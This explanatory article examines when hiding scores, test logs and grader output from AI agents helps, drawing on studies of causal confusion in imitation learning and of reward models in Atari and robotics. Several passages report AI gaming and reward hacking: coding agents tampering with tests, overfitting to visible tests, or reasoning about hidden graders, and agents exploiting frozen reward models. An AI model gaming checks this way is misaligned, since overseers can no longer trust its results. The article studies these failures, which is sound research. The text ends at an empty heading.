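# Hiding Scores, Logs and Grader Output from AI Agents: When It Helps and When It Fails

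## What is being withheld, and from which part of the system?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and observes the result. Examples include a chess program and a language model that repairs software by opening files and running commands. Developers train most such agents with a procedure that scores their behaviour and adjusts them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The agent can often see the score, or something close to it. A video game shows the score in a corner of the screen, a test suite writes a log of passes and failures, and a grader may save written reasons to a file.

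A consequence-correlated signal is anything in an agent's input that correlates with the reward or outcome of its actions. Such a signal can help with the task, but it can also make the agent's behaviour signal-keyed, meaning that its actions depend on the signal where they should depend on the task. For example, a coding agent that can read the tests for a function might write one that returns the right answers only for the tested inputs. A designer can try to prevent this by hiding the signal, but a trained agent has several parts that receive information separately, and hiding a score from one part usually leaves it available to another.

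### Observation, policy and reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, error and reward. An observation is anything the agent receives as input when it chooses an action. It can be pixels, sensor readings or, for a language model, all the text in its prompt, including the output of commands it ran earlier. A policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Reward is a single number that the agent receives at each time step, and the *Introduction* to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning calls it "the primary basis for altering the policy".

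*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, describes an agent that receives a state, picks an action, and one step later receives a reward together with the next state. The sequence is S0, A0, R1, S1, A1, R2 and so on. The reward for an action therefore comes too late to guide that action, though it could guide the next one.

The textbook's diagram shows the reward as an arrow into a box labelled "agent". That box contains both the policy and the learning algorithm that updates it, so the diagram doesn't show whether the reward reaches the policy.

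### Three receivers

The policy π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in language-model training, shift the policy's parameters along the gradient of log π(a | o), multiplied by an "advantage" that measures how well the attempt turned out. In a simple form of one popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the advantage is an attempt's reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same question. Four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 average 0.5, so the update pushes up the probability of every word in the two successes with weight 0.5 and pushes down the probability of every word in the two failures with the same weight. The reward affects the update through this multiplier and is not part of the observation o.

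In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward goes to the update algorithm, not to the policy. Sam Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compares the process to breeding the dogs that sit on command without ever giving any dog a biscuit. *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Ringer draws on, limits its version of the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. This limit is sensible because a designer can also feed the reward to the policy.

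Language models can infer from a prompt that a grader exists and what it probably rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking of this sort and found that it grew during training. For language models, then, Ringer seems hasty in concluding that a model that never sees reward will not learn the goal "get more reward".

The third receiver, the reward model, exists only in some systems. When nobody can write down a formula for the reward, developers train this second network to predict it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed people pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The reward model assigned a number to every observation and action. The researchers fitted it so that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 matched exp(sum of rewards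 in clip 1), divided by that same quantity plus its counterpart for clip 2. The update algorithm then used the predicted rewards to train the policy. Since the reward model and the policy both take observations as input, a score counter in the picture can reach either one, and a designer may blank it for one but forget the other.

Hiding the score can mean removing it from the policy's observations or from the reward model's inputs. Removing it from the update is different, because that means training on something else.

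The training update can use detailed feedback even when the policy does not see it while answering. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) worked with feedback such as a runtime error message showing the fault (division by zero), the line and the input that caused it. The policy answers a programming question without this feedback. A copy of the same model then receives the question and the feedback, and recomputes the probability of each word in the policy's answer. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's. This method reached 48.8% accuracy on a competitive-programming benchmark, against 41.2% for GRPO, which learns from the score alone. The experiment measured accuracy and did not test whether the policy had come to depend on the wrong things.

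Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, instead let the policy see the reward without updating its parameters. They put a language model's earlier answers into its prompt, each with its numerical reward. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, went further and trained policies whose only input was the history of rewards and past actions. These reached 95% of the performance of policies with full information when steering a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole and 70% in a car-racing game. A reward that changes at every step carries a good deal of information about where the agent is, since a drop after a turn, for example, means the turn was probably wrong.

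### When the signal comes, where it stands, who can change it

Signals differ in when they appear relative to the agent's choice, what the agent can do to them, and whether they show a cause of the outcome, an effect of the action, or the grader's output.

| Signal | When it reaches the policy | Causal position | What the agent can do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score on the screen | After one action, before the next | Output of the game's scoring rule | Raise it by playing; overwriting it would take a bug |
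| Dashboard brake light | At once when the car brakes | Effect of the action, with no part in grading | Switch it on by braking |
| Unit-test log | After a test run, often before the final answer | Reports faults in the code; also grader output if the same tests set the grade | Change it by changing the code, or the tests if it has write access |
| Leaderboard score | After one submission, before the next | Output of the grader | Move it by submitting again |
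| Grader's written reasons | After the attempt is over | Output of the grader | Shape them by writing what the grader likes |

A signal can affect an agent's behaviour only if it is available before the agent acts. A grader's reasons come too late to change the attempt they describe, but they can change the next one if somebody pastes them into the prompt or the file containing them is still on disk when the agent starts again. A test file that contains the expected outputs can affect even the first attempt, because it is available before the agent starts writing.

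An agent should act on information about what causes success or failure, not on the verdict that results, but a test log can contain both. The line number of a crash points to a fault that makes the program fail, and a competent programmer would want it. The count of passed tests in the same log is the grader's output if those tests set the grade. Withholding the whole log hides the line number along with the count.

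A system can also withhold control from the agent. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment at "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge", so an agent may know exactly how its reward is produced and still be unable to set it at will. In real software, the agent often can set it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, separates tampering with the tests, fixtures or expected outputs from overfitting to tests the agent can see. In one case of overfitting, an agent working on a PHP library shaped a branch of the program around the configuration in a visible test. Making the tests read-only would have prevented tampering but not this overfitting. Hiding the tests does not replace file permissions either, because an agent can overwrite a folder without having read the files in it. The study also lists a behaviour that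 requires neither read nor write access, in which the agent reasons about hidden tests and the grader's mechanics when it decides on a patch.

### Withheld in training, or withheld in use

A designer can also hide a signal at one stage and show it at another. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) presents a method for the common case where critiques are available in training but not afterwards. The model answers a question, receives a critique, and revises its answer with the critique in its prompt. It is then trained to produce the revised answer from the question alone. Byrd and colleagues similarly used their reward-reading policy as a teacher. It labelled the right action in each situation that a second policy encountered, and the second policy learned to act on ordinary observations alone, so it did not need to see the reward when it was used.

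In both cases the signal shapes the policy but is never an input to the final version. Showing the policy a score throughout training and then removing it at deployment is riskier. If the policy has come to rely on the score, its behaviour gets worse once it is deployed, when the developer has the least chance to correct it. If the score is instead absent in training and present in use, the policy has had no chance to learn to depend on it from those tasks, although a language model may have learned to do so in earlier training.

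### A drawing of the brake light

Correlation in a record of behaviour does not establish what the behaviour depends on. The standard tool for distinguishing correlation from causal dependence is a causal graph, a drawing in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a human driver whose car has a dashboard light that comes on with the brake. A pedestrian in the road causes the driver to brake now, and also caused the driver to brake a moment ago, because the pedestrian was already there. The earlier braking causes the light to be on now. The light being on now and the driver braking now do not cause each other.

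The light and the braking still occur together because the road hazard leads to both. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on learning from recorded decisions, treats the hazard as a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. The light is a nuisance variable, which correlates with the right action but does not cause it. A program that learns to drive by copying the record may brake because the light is on. This error is an example of causal confusion, which means mistaking a correlate or an effect of the right action for its cause. De Haan and colleagues also produced it in simulated control tasks.

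Intervening on a variable exposes the mistake. It means setting the variable by hand, which erases every arrow leading into it in the drawing. In an invented example, a record covers 1,000 moments of driving. The light is on in 100 of them, and the driver brakes in 90 of those. It is off in the other 900, and the driver brakes in 10 of those, so braking is about eighty times as likely with the light on. If a coin flip controls the light instead, the driver, who is watching the road, brakes in about 10% of moments whether the light is on or off. In the usual notation, p(braking | light on) is 0.9, while p(braking | do(light on)) is 0.1. Under the same intervention, the program that copied the record brakes mostly when the coin turns the light on.

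### Changing the number on the display

The same method works on a reward. For an agent in reinforcement learning, the arrows run from action to outcome, from outcome to reward and, if the designer displays the reward, from reward to display. The designer can cut the arrow from reward to display, show a different number and observe what the policy does.

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed this test under the name "reward side-channels". The experimenter trains an agent that observes its reward from the previous step, then alters the observed reward at test time and measures how much the agent keeps pursuing the original reward or switches to the new one. Hubinger also wanted to compare this agent with one that never sees a reward and one that sees, before each choice, the reward every available action would bring. The latter could maximize its immediate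 reward by picking the action with the largest number. He also recommended a network with memory, so that the agent could add up its rewards over several steps if that helped.

The test was meant to distinguish two ways a trained policy can represent a goal. Training may have stored the goal in the policy's parameters, which Hubinger calls internalization, or the policy may have learned to read the goal from its environment, which he calls modeling. For example, an agent might be trained with one point for each apple it collects and none for pears, while a display shows its last reward. At test time, the display instead shows one point for pears and zero for apples. An agent that has internalized the goal keeps collecting apples, or perhaps gets confused and does badly by either standard. An agent that reads its goal from the display switches to pears. Hubinger suggested variants in which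 the display is noisy or the agent has to work to see the reward.

A switch to pears would show that the agent depends on the display, but it would be weaker evidence of the agent's goals than the two labels suggest. The policies of Byrd and colleagues, for example, receive only rewards and their own past actions as input. If the number began to rise near some other spot, they would presumably steer there, and Hubinger's test would classify them as modeling. Yet a rule as simple as "carry on while the number rises, turn when it falls" could produce that behaviour. This hardly matters when deciding what to withhold, since the agent depends on the display either way.

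Showing a policy its reward does not appear to be enough to make it depend on that reward. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models their earlier attempts with the rewards attached, much as Song and colleagues had done, and then flipped the rewards, randomized them or left them out. The models improved over repeated attempts almost equally in every condition. When the researchers held the attempts fixed and varied only the rewards, across six models and two coding benchmarks, only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs did better with true rewards than with both flipped and random ones. The six models were small and mid-sized, and none had gone through training in which reading the displayed reward helped, which is the first step in Hubinger's design. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model in the middle of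 reinforcement learning, and its dependence on reward information did grow. As training went on, the model more often followed a hint in the prompt about what would earn reward, against the direct instruction beside it.

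## Why can more information make an imitating agent worse?

An imitating agent learns from recordings of an expert and receives no reward, so any harm from an extra observation must come through the inputs the policy uses to choose an action. This makes imitation a simpler setting than reinforcement learning for studying the problem. Several experiments since 2019 have found that policies given more information performed worse, even though a policy can in principle ignore whatever it does not need. In some of these experiments, the better-informed policy also predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

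### Learning from an expert's recordings

Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. A developer collects pairs of an observation o and the action a that the expert took, then adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log π(a | o) over all the pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training an image classifier on labelled photographs. The developer doesn't need to write a formula for the reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which a person can demonstrate more easily than specify.

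A driver's action changes the next view of the road, whereas an image classifier's answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. The expert's actions therefore help produce the observations while the expert drives, but the policy's own actions do so once it takes over. If a robot hand closes slightly off-centre, it gets a view of the object that never occurred in the recordings, so its next movement is less reliable, and the errors can accumulate. Engineers call this change in the observations distribution shift.

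Distribution shift explains why cloned policies fail, but not why more information would make them more likely to fail. De Haan and colleagues proposed that some observations still predict the right action after the policy takes over, while others no longer do. A policy that observes more has more chances to rely on a correlation that will not last.

### The dashboard and the causal graph

Their thought experiment uses the car with the brake light on its dashboard. Two networks with the same architecture learn from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low error on the recordings. On the road, model B drives well, but model A does not because it brakes only when the light is already on.

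The causal graph behind it has three layers: the previous moment Z = (previous state, previous action), the present observation, and the expert's action. Z affects every part of the present observation, including the pedestrian's position and the dashboard light. Only the parts that the expert responds to, such as the pedestrian, affect the expert's action. The light does not affect the action, but it correlates with braking because Z is a confounder.

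When the policy takes over, the previous action in Z is the policy's own. This changes how the light relates to the right action but not how the pedestrian does, because a driver should brake for a pedestrian no matter who was driving a moment ago.

De Haan and colleagues formalize this by treating any shift in the observations X as an intervention on X. A policy that matches the expert's response p(A | do(X)) for every possible X is therefore robust to every such shift. They prove that a model can match those responses only if its causal graph has the correct arrows into the action. Under intervention, a variable makes no difference to the action exactly when no arrow runs from it to the action, so two models that agree about every intervention must also agree about these arrows. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. This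 rules out, for example, two influences that cancel exactly.

The theorem requires agreement on every possible observation, but a real car meets a much narrower range, so a policy that relies slightly on the light may still drive well on the roads it uses. Relying only on the true causes also doesn't guarantee good driving. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, define a robust policy as one whose action has the same distribution when the causes stay fixed and the nuisance variables change. They point out that a policy that always outputs the same action satisfies this definition.

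### A rule that is 98% accurate and never brakes

A useless rule can score well. Suppose the 1,000 moments in the earlier record are video frames, the expert brakes in 10 separate runs of 10 frames, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each run, when the expert has begun to brake but the light is still off, and on the first frame after each run, when the expert has released the brake but the light is still on. That makes 2 × 10 = 20 errors in 1,000 frames, or 98% accuracy.

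On the road, the light shows what the policy itself did in the previous frame. If b(t) is 1 when the car brakes at frame t and 0 when it does not, the rule becomes b(t) = b(t − 1). The car therefore brakes in every frame or never brakes, depending on whether the light was on at the start.

A rule that never brakes is right on 900 of the 1,000 recorded frames, so its accuracy is 90%. The light rule is 98% accurate, but if the light is off at the start, it also never brakes. Its extra eight points come from frames in which the expert was already braking, and it misses all ten decisions to start braking.

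Another rule responds to pedestrians, but it brakes one frame late and releases the brake two frames late. It makes three errors per run, 30 in all, and scores 97%. It brakes for all ten pedestrians. A developer choosing between the two rules by accuracy would pick the one that never brakes.

A longer recording of the same kind does not change the percentages. In 10,000 frames with 100 braking runs, the light rule makes 200 errors and is again 98% accurate. More data can still help, because a flexible network trained on 200 exceptions is more likely to learn about pedestrians than one trained on 20. But the network may then learn a mixture of the two rules, and the recordings contain few frames that test the mixture where it matters, when a pedestrian is close and the light is off. Such frames are rare because a good driver has been braking for a while by the time a pedestrian is close.

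### Five tasks with the previous action in view

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards. The other three, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, are Atari video games. The experts were policies the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning.

They cloned each expert twice, using the same demonstrations and network architecture, but gave only one clone the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added this action to the list of numbers describing the state, and gave the other clone random noise in the same place. In the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the action on the screen, and gave the other clone the unaltered picture. The noise is a sensible control because both clones get an input of the same size, and the only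 difference is whether the extra number is informative.

All the policies reached nearly zero error on expert recordings set aside from training, but they performed very differently in the tasks. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's reward. The clones that could see it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level or never reached it. In Pong, the clone with the extra symbol had lower error on the set-aside recordings but earned less reward in play. The researchers presented these results as curves averaged over five runs, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

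Two later studies used the same design and published scores for individual games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. Plain behavioural cloning scored lower in all 15 when the picture included the previous action. The score fell from 8,645.8 to 3,597.1 in Qbert, from 5,661.5 to 4,270.2 in UpNDown and from 318.7 to 291.0 in Enduro, but barely changed in Freeway (22.43 to 22.14). In the median game, the score fell by about a quarter.

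*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) found a weaker and less regular effect in 27 Atari games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the clones averaged 82.0% without the previous action and 73.2% with it. Eighteen games got worse, eight got better and one did not change. The eight that got better include two of the three Atari games from the original experiment. Scores rose from 226.2 to 241.4 in Enduro and from 3,782.1 to 4,221.1 in UpNDown. In Pong, the third game, they fell only from 3.7 to 3.2.

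The size of the effect therefore depends on the demonstrations and the set-up, not just the game. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) suggest a likely reason in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, where they argue that imitating agents tend to copy the previous action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time. People tend to hold a joystick in one direction for a while, whereas the demonstrations of Park and colleagues came from a trained network, which may switch actions more often. Neither study tested this explanation.

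### A driving policy with and without its own history

In all these experiments, the experimenters deliberately added the misleading variable to the observation. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern while choosing ordinary design features for *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They used 2.5 million frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* to train a policy to imitate the driving of the game's own navigation system. The policy received the front camera's image and an overhead drawing of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the drawing also showed the car's own recent positions.

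The researchers tested each version at two highway locations and six urban intersections absent from the training data, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time at each. If the car stopped for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention. The researchers also measured how well each version predicted the expert's actions in set-aside recordings. They call this measure perplexity, but it is actually the cross-entropy (the average −log probability). Lower values are better.

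| Overhead drawing | Own history shown | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at the top | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Direction of travel at the top | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
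| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

In the version with the direction of travel at the top, adding the history improved prediction but roughly halved the distance between interventions and about doubled both interventions and collisions per 100 metres. The version with north at the top also predicted better and drove worse with the history, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one training run. The spreads are wide, especially for collisions. The distances also don't match the intervention rates if the unit is metres, since 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would put them about 77 metres apart. Comparing rows is therefore safer than relying on any single value.

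Wang and colleagues blamed behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data. De Haan and colleagues reprinted the direction-of-travel rows as strong evidence of causal confusion, reasoning that a history of positions carries information about previous actions. Their explanation fits the numbers well, but nobody changed the history during a drive to see whether the car's actions would change with it.

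Extra information may also do harm in a different way. In another variant of the same experiment, adding a coarse road map to the direction-of-travel drawing reduced the distance between interventions from 268.95 to 218.94 and made prediction slightly worse, raising perplexity from 0.989 to 1.010. A misleading shortcut should have improved prediction, so the map may simply have made the input harder to learn from.

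### Why set-aside recordings do not reveal the fault

Developers usually detect overfitting by testing a model on data held out of training. That check fails here because the held-out recordings come from the same expert. The light comes on just after the expert brakes in those recordings too, so the light rule is again about 98% accurate. The check averages errors over situations that the expert's driving produces, so it doesn't measure whether the policy is safe in the situations that its own driving produces.

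The check does detect missing information. When Wang and colleagues removed the front camera's picture, perplexity rose from 0.989 to 1.378 with the direction of travel at the top, and from 0.969 to 1.516 with north at the top. These policies could not predict the expert, and the researchers did not test them on the road. A developer who chooses observations by this measure will therefore keep the useful ones, but also any nuisance variable that predicts the expert.

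The true causes are also hard to identify through closer statistical analysis of the recordings. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, a nuisance variable, carried 0.654. Ranking the variables by how well they predict the action would put the nuisance variable above one of the causes.

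A common method of causal discovery instead tests whether a variable still carries information once the confounder is known. Given the previous state and action, the three figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so none of the three variables would count as a cause under this test. The figures are this low because MountainCar's physics is deterministic. The previous state and action already fix the present state, so the present state adds almost no information. De Haan and colleagues concluded that finding the causes requires intervention, and their remedy is to let the policy act in the environment or to query the expert.

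Stopping training early does not solve the problem either. Park and colleagues held out five expert demonstrations of Pong in which the screen showed the previous action, and tracked the policy's accuracy on them and its game score during training. Accuracy and score did not move together, so choosing the most accurate version of the policy would not have selected the version that played best.

### Robots and cars in 2025 and 2026

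Recent experiments show a similar loss on physical robots. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory. One version of the policy received only the current camera images and joint positions, while another also received a series of past observations.

| Task | Success with current observation only | Success with history added |
|---|---|---|
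| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% |

History helped the robot in two tasks and hurt it in the other two, even though a robot without memory cannot know which drawers it has opened. In the marshmallow task, the policy with history sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration. One would expect this from a policy that follows the sequence of past events more than the present scene. The individual differences in the marshmallow and mug tasks are uncertain, because most of the percentages look like the results of about twenty attempts.

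Sobol Mark and colleagues also simulated a robot that had to enter a seven-digit code on buttons whose positions changed every time, so it needed to keep track of how many it had pressed. The researchers gave the robot's network extra training in predicting that count. Its predictions improved on new recordings of the expert, but on the robot's own attempts, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

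They conclude that the main problem is coverage, meaning that the demonstrations contain only a small part of the histories a robot can produce. This is compatible with the causal account. If the recordings included many moments with the brake light on and no reason to brake, the light would stop predicting the expert's action and the policy would have to use something else. But it suggests a different remedy, which is to collect more demonstrations. On the mug task, with enough demonstrations, the policy with full history performed as well as the researchers' own method, which shows the policy only a few selected past frames. More data can therefore sometimes correct causal confusion even when the policy still sees the misleading variable.

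Research on self-driving cars describes the same gap between predicting a recording and driving. An "open-loop" test compares a policy's output with a recorded drive, while a "closed-loop" test lets the policy control the car, usually in a simulator. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the poor closed-loop results of driving systems trained by behavior cloning to causal confusion. Its own system outperformed earlier ones on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, but its mean success rate was only 48.64%.

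The car's own motion may be one source of the problem in these systems. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners that receive the car's motion state directly and use it as a shortcut around understanding the scene. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a system can reach competitive driving performance using only the car's own status and navigation information. A car that is slowing down will usually still be slowing down a moment later, so its motion works much like the brake light. But unlike the light, the car's motion is something a driver needs to know, so masking it would remove useful information.

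Researchers sometimes attribute a failure to causal confusion without testing for it. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a policy for pushing a T-shaped block got substantially worse as its history lengthened, in one simulator but not in the other tasks. The paper offers causal confusion as a hypothesis and suggests that the simulator's sparse, bright images may have made it worse by making unrelated situations look alike. Poor performance with a long history does not show which observation the policy relied on.

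### From a brake light to a score

The brake light is an effect of the agent's action and, unlike a score, has nothing to do with grading. The same is true of the previous action in the benchmark experiments, and Wen and colleagues note that all of de Haan and colleagues' experiments involve only that variable. None of these experiments shows what happens when the extra observation is a reward.

A variable can also mislead without being an effect of the action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and will then reach for the wrong place when somebody moves the bowl. Like the brake light, the bowl predicts the right action in the recordings but can stop predicting it once the agent is in use.

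A game score can meet the same two conditions, and Park and colleagues tested this in Pong. They cloned a Pong player from ordinary screen images, which include the score, and from images with the score masked. Each policy then played with the score visible and with it masked. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the final point difference ranges from −21 to 21.

| Training images | Result with score visible | Result with score masked |
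|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 3.1 ± 1.4 | −15.6 ± 9.2 |
| Score masked | 15.9 ± 0.4 | 16.6 ± 0.6 |

The drop to −15.6 shows that the first policy depended on that part of the screen, although some of the loss may come from the mask itself, which the policy had never seen before. The first column is the better comparison because both policies played on the normal screen and differed only in their training. Hiding the score during training raised the result from 3.1 to 15.9. The policy trained without the score also played almost as well with the score visible as with it hidden.

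Nobody added this score by hand, so the experiment answers one objection to the earlier benchmarks. It does not show why a score would predict a paddle movement. Perhaps the recorded games are so similar that the expert's next move can be predicted from the score, which indicates the stage of the game. A weaker player soon reaches scores that rarely or never occurred in the recordings, and the cue then fails, as the brake light does.

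The result is weaker evidence about agents that learn from reward. The cloned player received no reward for winning points, so its dependence on the score doesn't show that it was pursuing a high one. A reinforcement learning agent also practises in situations that its own actions produce, which removes much of the shift that reveals a cloned policy's flaws. De Haan and colleagues saw a hint of this on Hopper with Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, in which the imitator acts in the environment during training and earns reward for behaving like the expert. Showing it the previous action made no significant difference to the training curve. Such practice can correct an agent's reliance on a misleading cue if following the cue leads to low reward during training, but not if following it earns high reward, as can happen when the cue is the score itself.

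## When do game-playing agents and reward models learn to read the score?

An agent that learns from reward would unlearn the brake-light rule with practice. Suppose it loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. If it follows the rule and starts with the light off, it soon hits one. During training it sometimes tries other actions, and an attempt in which it happens to brake for a pedestrian scores far better than the rest. The update then makes braking more likely in similar frames. The light was off in that frame, but also in thousands of frames where braking was pointless, so the agent can only use the pedestrian to tell when to brake.

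Training does not correct an agent for relying on a sign that stays reliable throughout. If two rules choose the same action in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so the update does not favour either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn "run to the right" instead of "get the coin", and nobody will notice until the coin is placed somewhere else.

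Pong is a less obvious case. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position shows roughly how high the ball is. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe agents that use this paddle to estimate the ball's height. When they altered the game's memory so that the paddle stands still while the ball flies towards the agent, the agents played worse, although the change should not affect a player who follows the ball.

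The researchers also compared agents and people on one altered version of each of 15 games. IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that held up best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them, while people's scores rose sharply in 11. Such a drop shows that an agent relied on something the change removed, but it doesn't always show what that was.

How widely an agent explores also affects how many false dependences survive. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* that even agents learning from their own experience fall into causal confusion when they explore too little. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) warn in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, a confused policy can look optimal if most of the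 data contain the misleading correlation.

### Blacking out the score in Atari

A game's reward is usually the change in its score, so a reward model could predict the reward from the displayed score alone and learn nothing about the game. Christiano and colleagues prevented this in 2017 by replacing the score area with a black background in all seven of their Atari games. They also blanked the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. They hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent, because ending the game when the player dies reveals that dying is bad.

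The mask hid the score from both the policy and the reward model, because they took the same images as input. The researchers added it as a precaution and did not publish a comparison with the score visible, so their work does not show that the reward model would have used it. The masked screen could still be enough to learn from. With 3,300 comparisons generated from the true game reward, agents in BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to agents trained directly on that reward, but agents in Space Invaders and Breakout never caught up.

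A reward model does not act, so it cannot learn from its own mistakes the way a policy does. Somebody has to label the situations that the policy finds and the reward model scores wrongly. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced extremely long rallies.

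Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, blacked out the score in nine games. When they stopped updating the finished reward models and trained new agents on them, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Hiding the score had removed one shortcut, but the agents found other loopholes. The researchers saw lasting reward hacking only with these frozen models, because otherwise an annotator could mark down the exploits as they appeared.

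Reward models can also fail this way when there is no score to hide. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 52,326 comparisons of a simulated robot feeding a patient. It predicted the preferred attempt in new pairs with 97.6% accuracy. But in most attempts the robot approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the head. A robot trained on this reward succeeded 60.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for one trained on the true reward.

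In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, Tien and colleagues stopped giving the model joint angles and angular velocities, which did not affect the true reward. The resulting policy improved drastically. Hiding inputs that did affect the reward made such errors worse.

### Why one reward model used the score and another the ball

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, left the score on the screen and examined how it affected reward models. They trained a network to predict the true reward, which was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise, from the four latest frames of an expert's play. Then they blurred one small region of the image at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction depended most on the ball's position in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and on the score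 in Seaquest, a submarine shooting game.

Breakout displays a score too, but updates it one time step after the reward. When the network has to predict the reward for breaking a brick, the display still shows the old score. Seaquest updates its score immediately, so the newest frame already shows a different score from the previous one. The network doesn't need to recognise digits, because any change in the score's pixels means that the player has scored.

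Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model still gave the right outputs at the right times, while the Seaquest model's outputs became very noisy. They also trained new policies with and without the score on the screen, using either the true reward or the learned one. They then measured the true game reward each policy earned.

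| Game and screen | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The damaged Seaquest model still trained a policy that earned 540, about three quarters of what the undamaged model achieved. The policies in the left-hand column were trained on the true reward, without the reward model, and they also earned less with the score removed, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. Some of the loss in the right-hand column may therefore have nothing to do with the reward model. The display may have helped the policies play, or the runs may simply have varied, since the researchers gave one figure per condition and no spread.

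### How a wrong reward can train a fair policy

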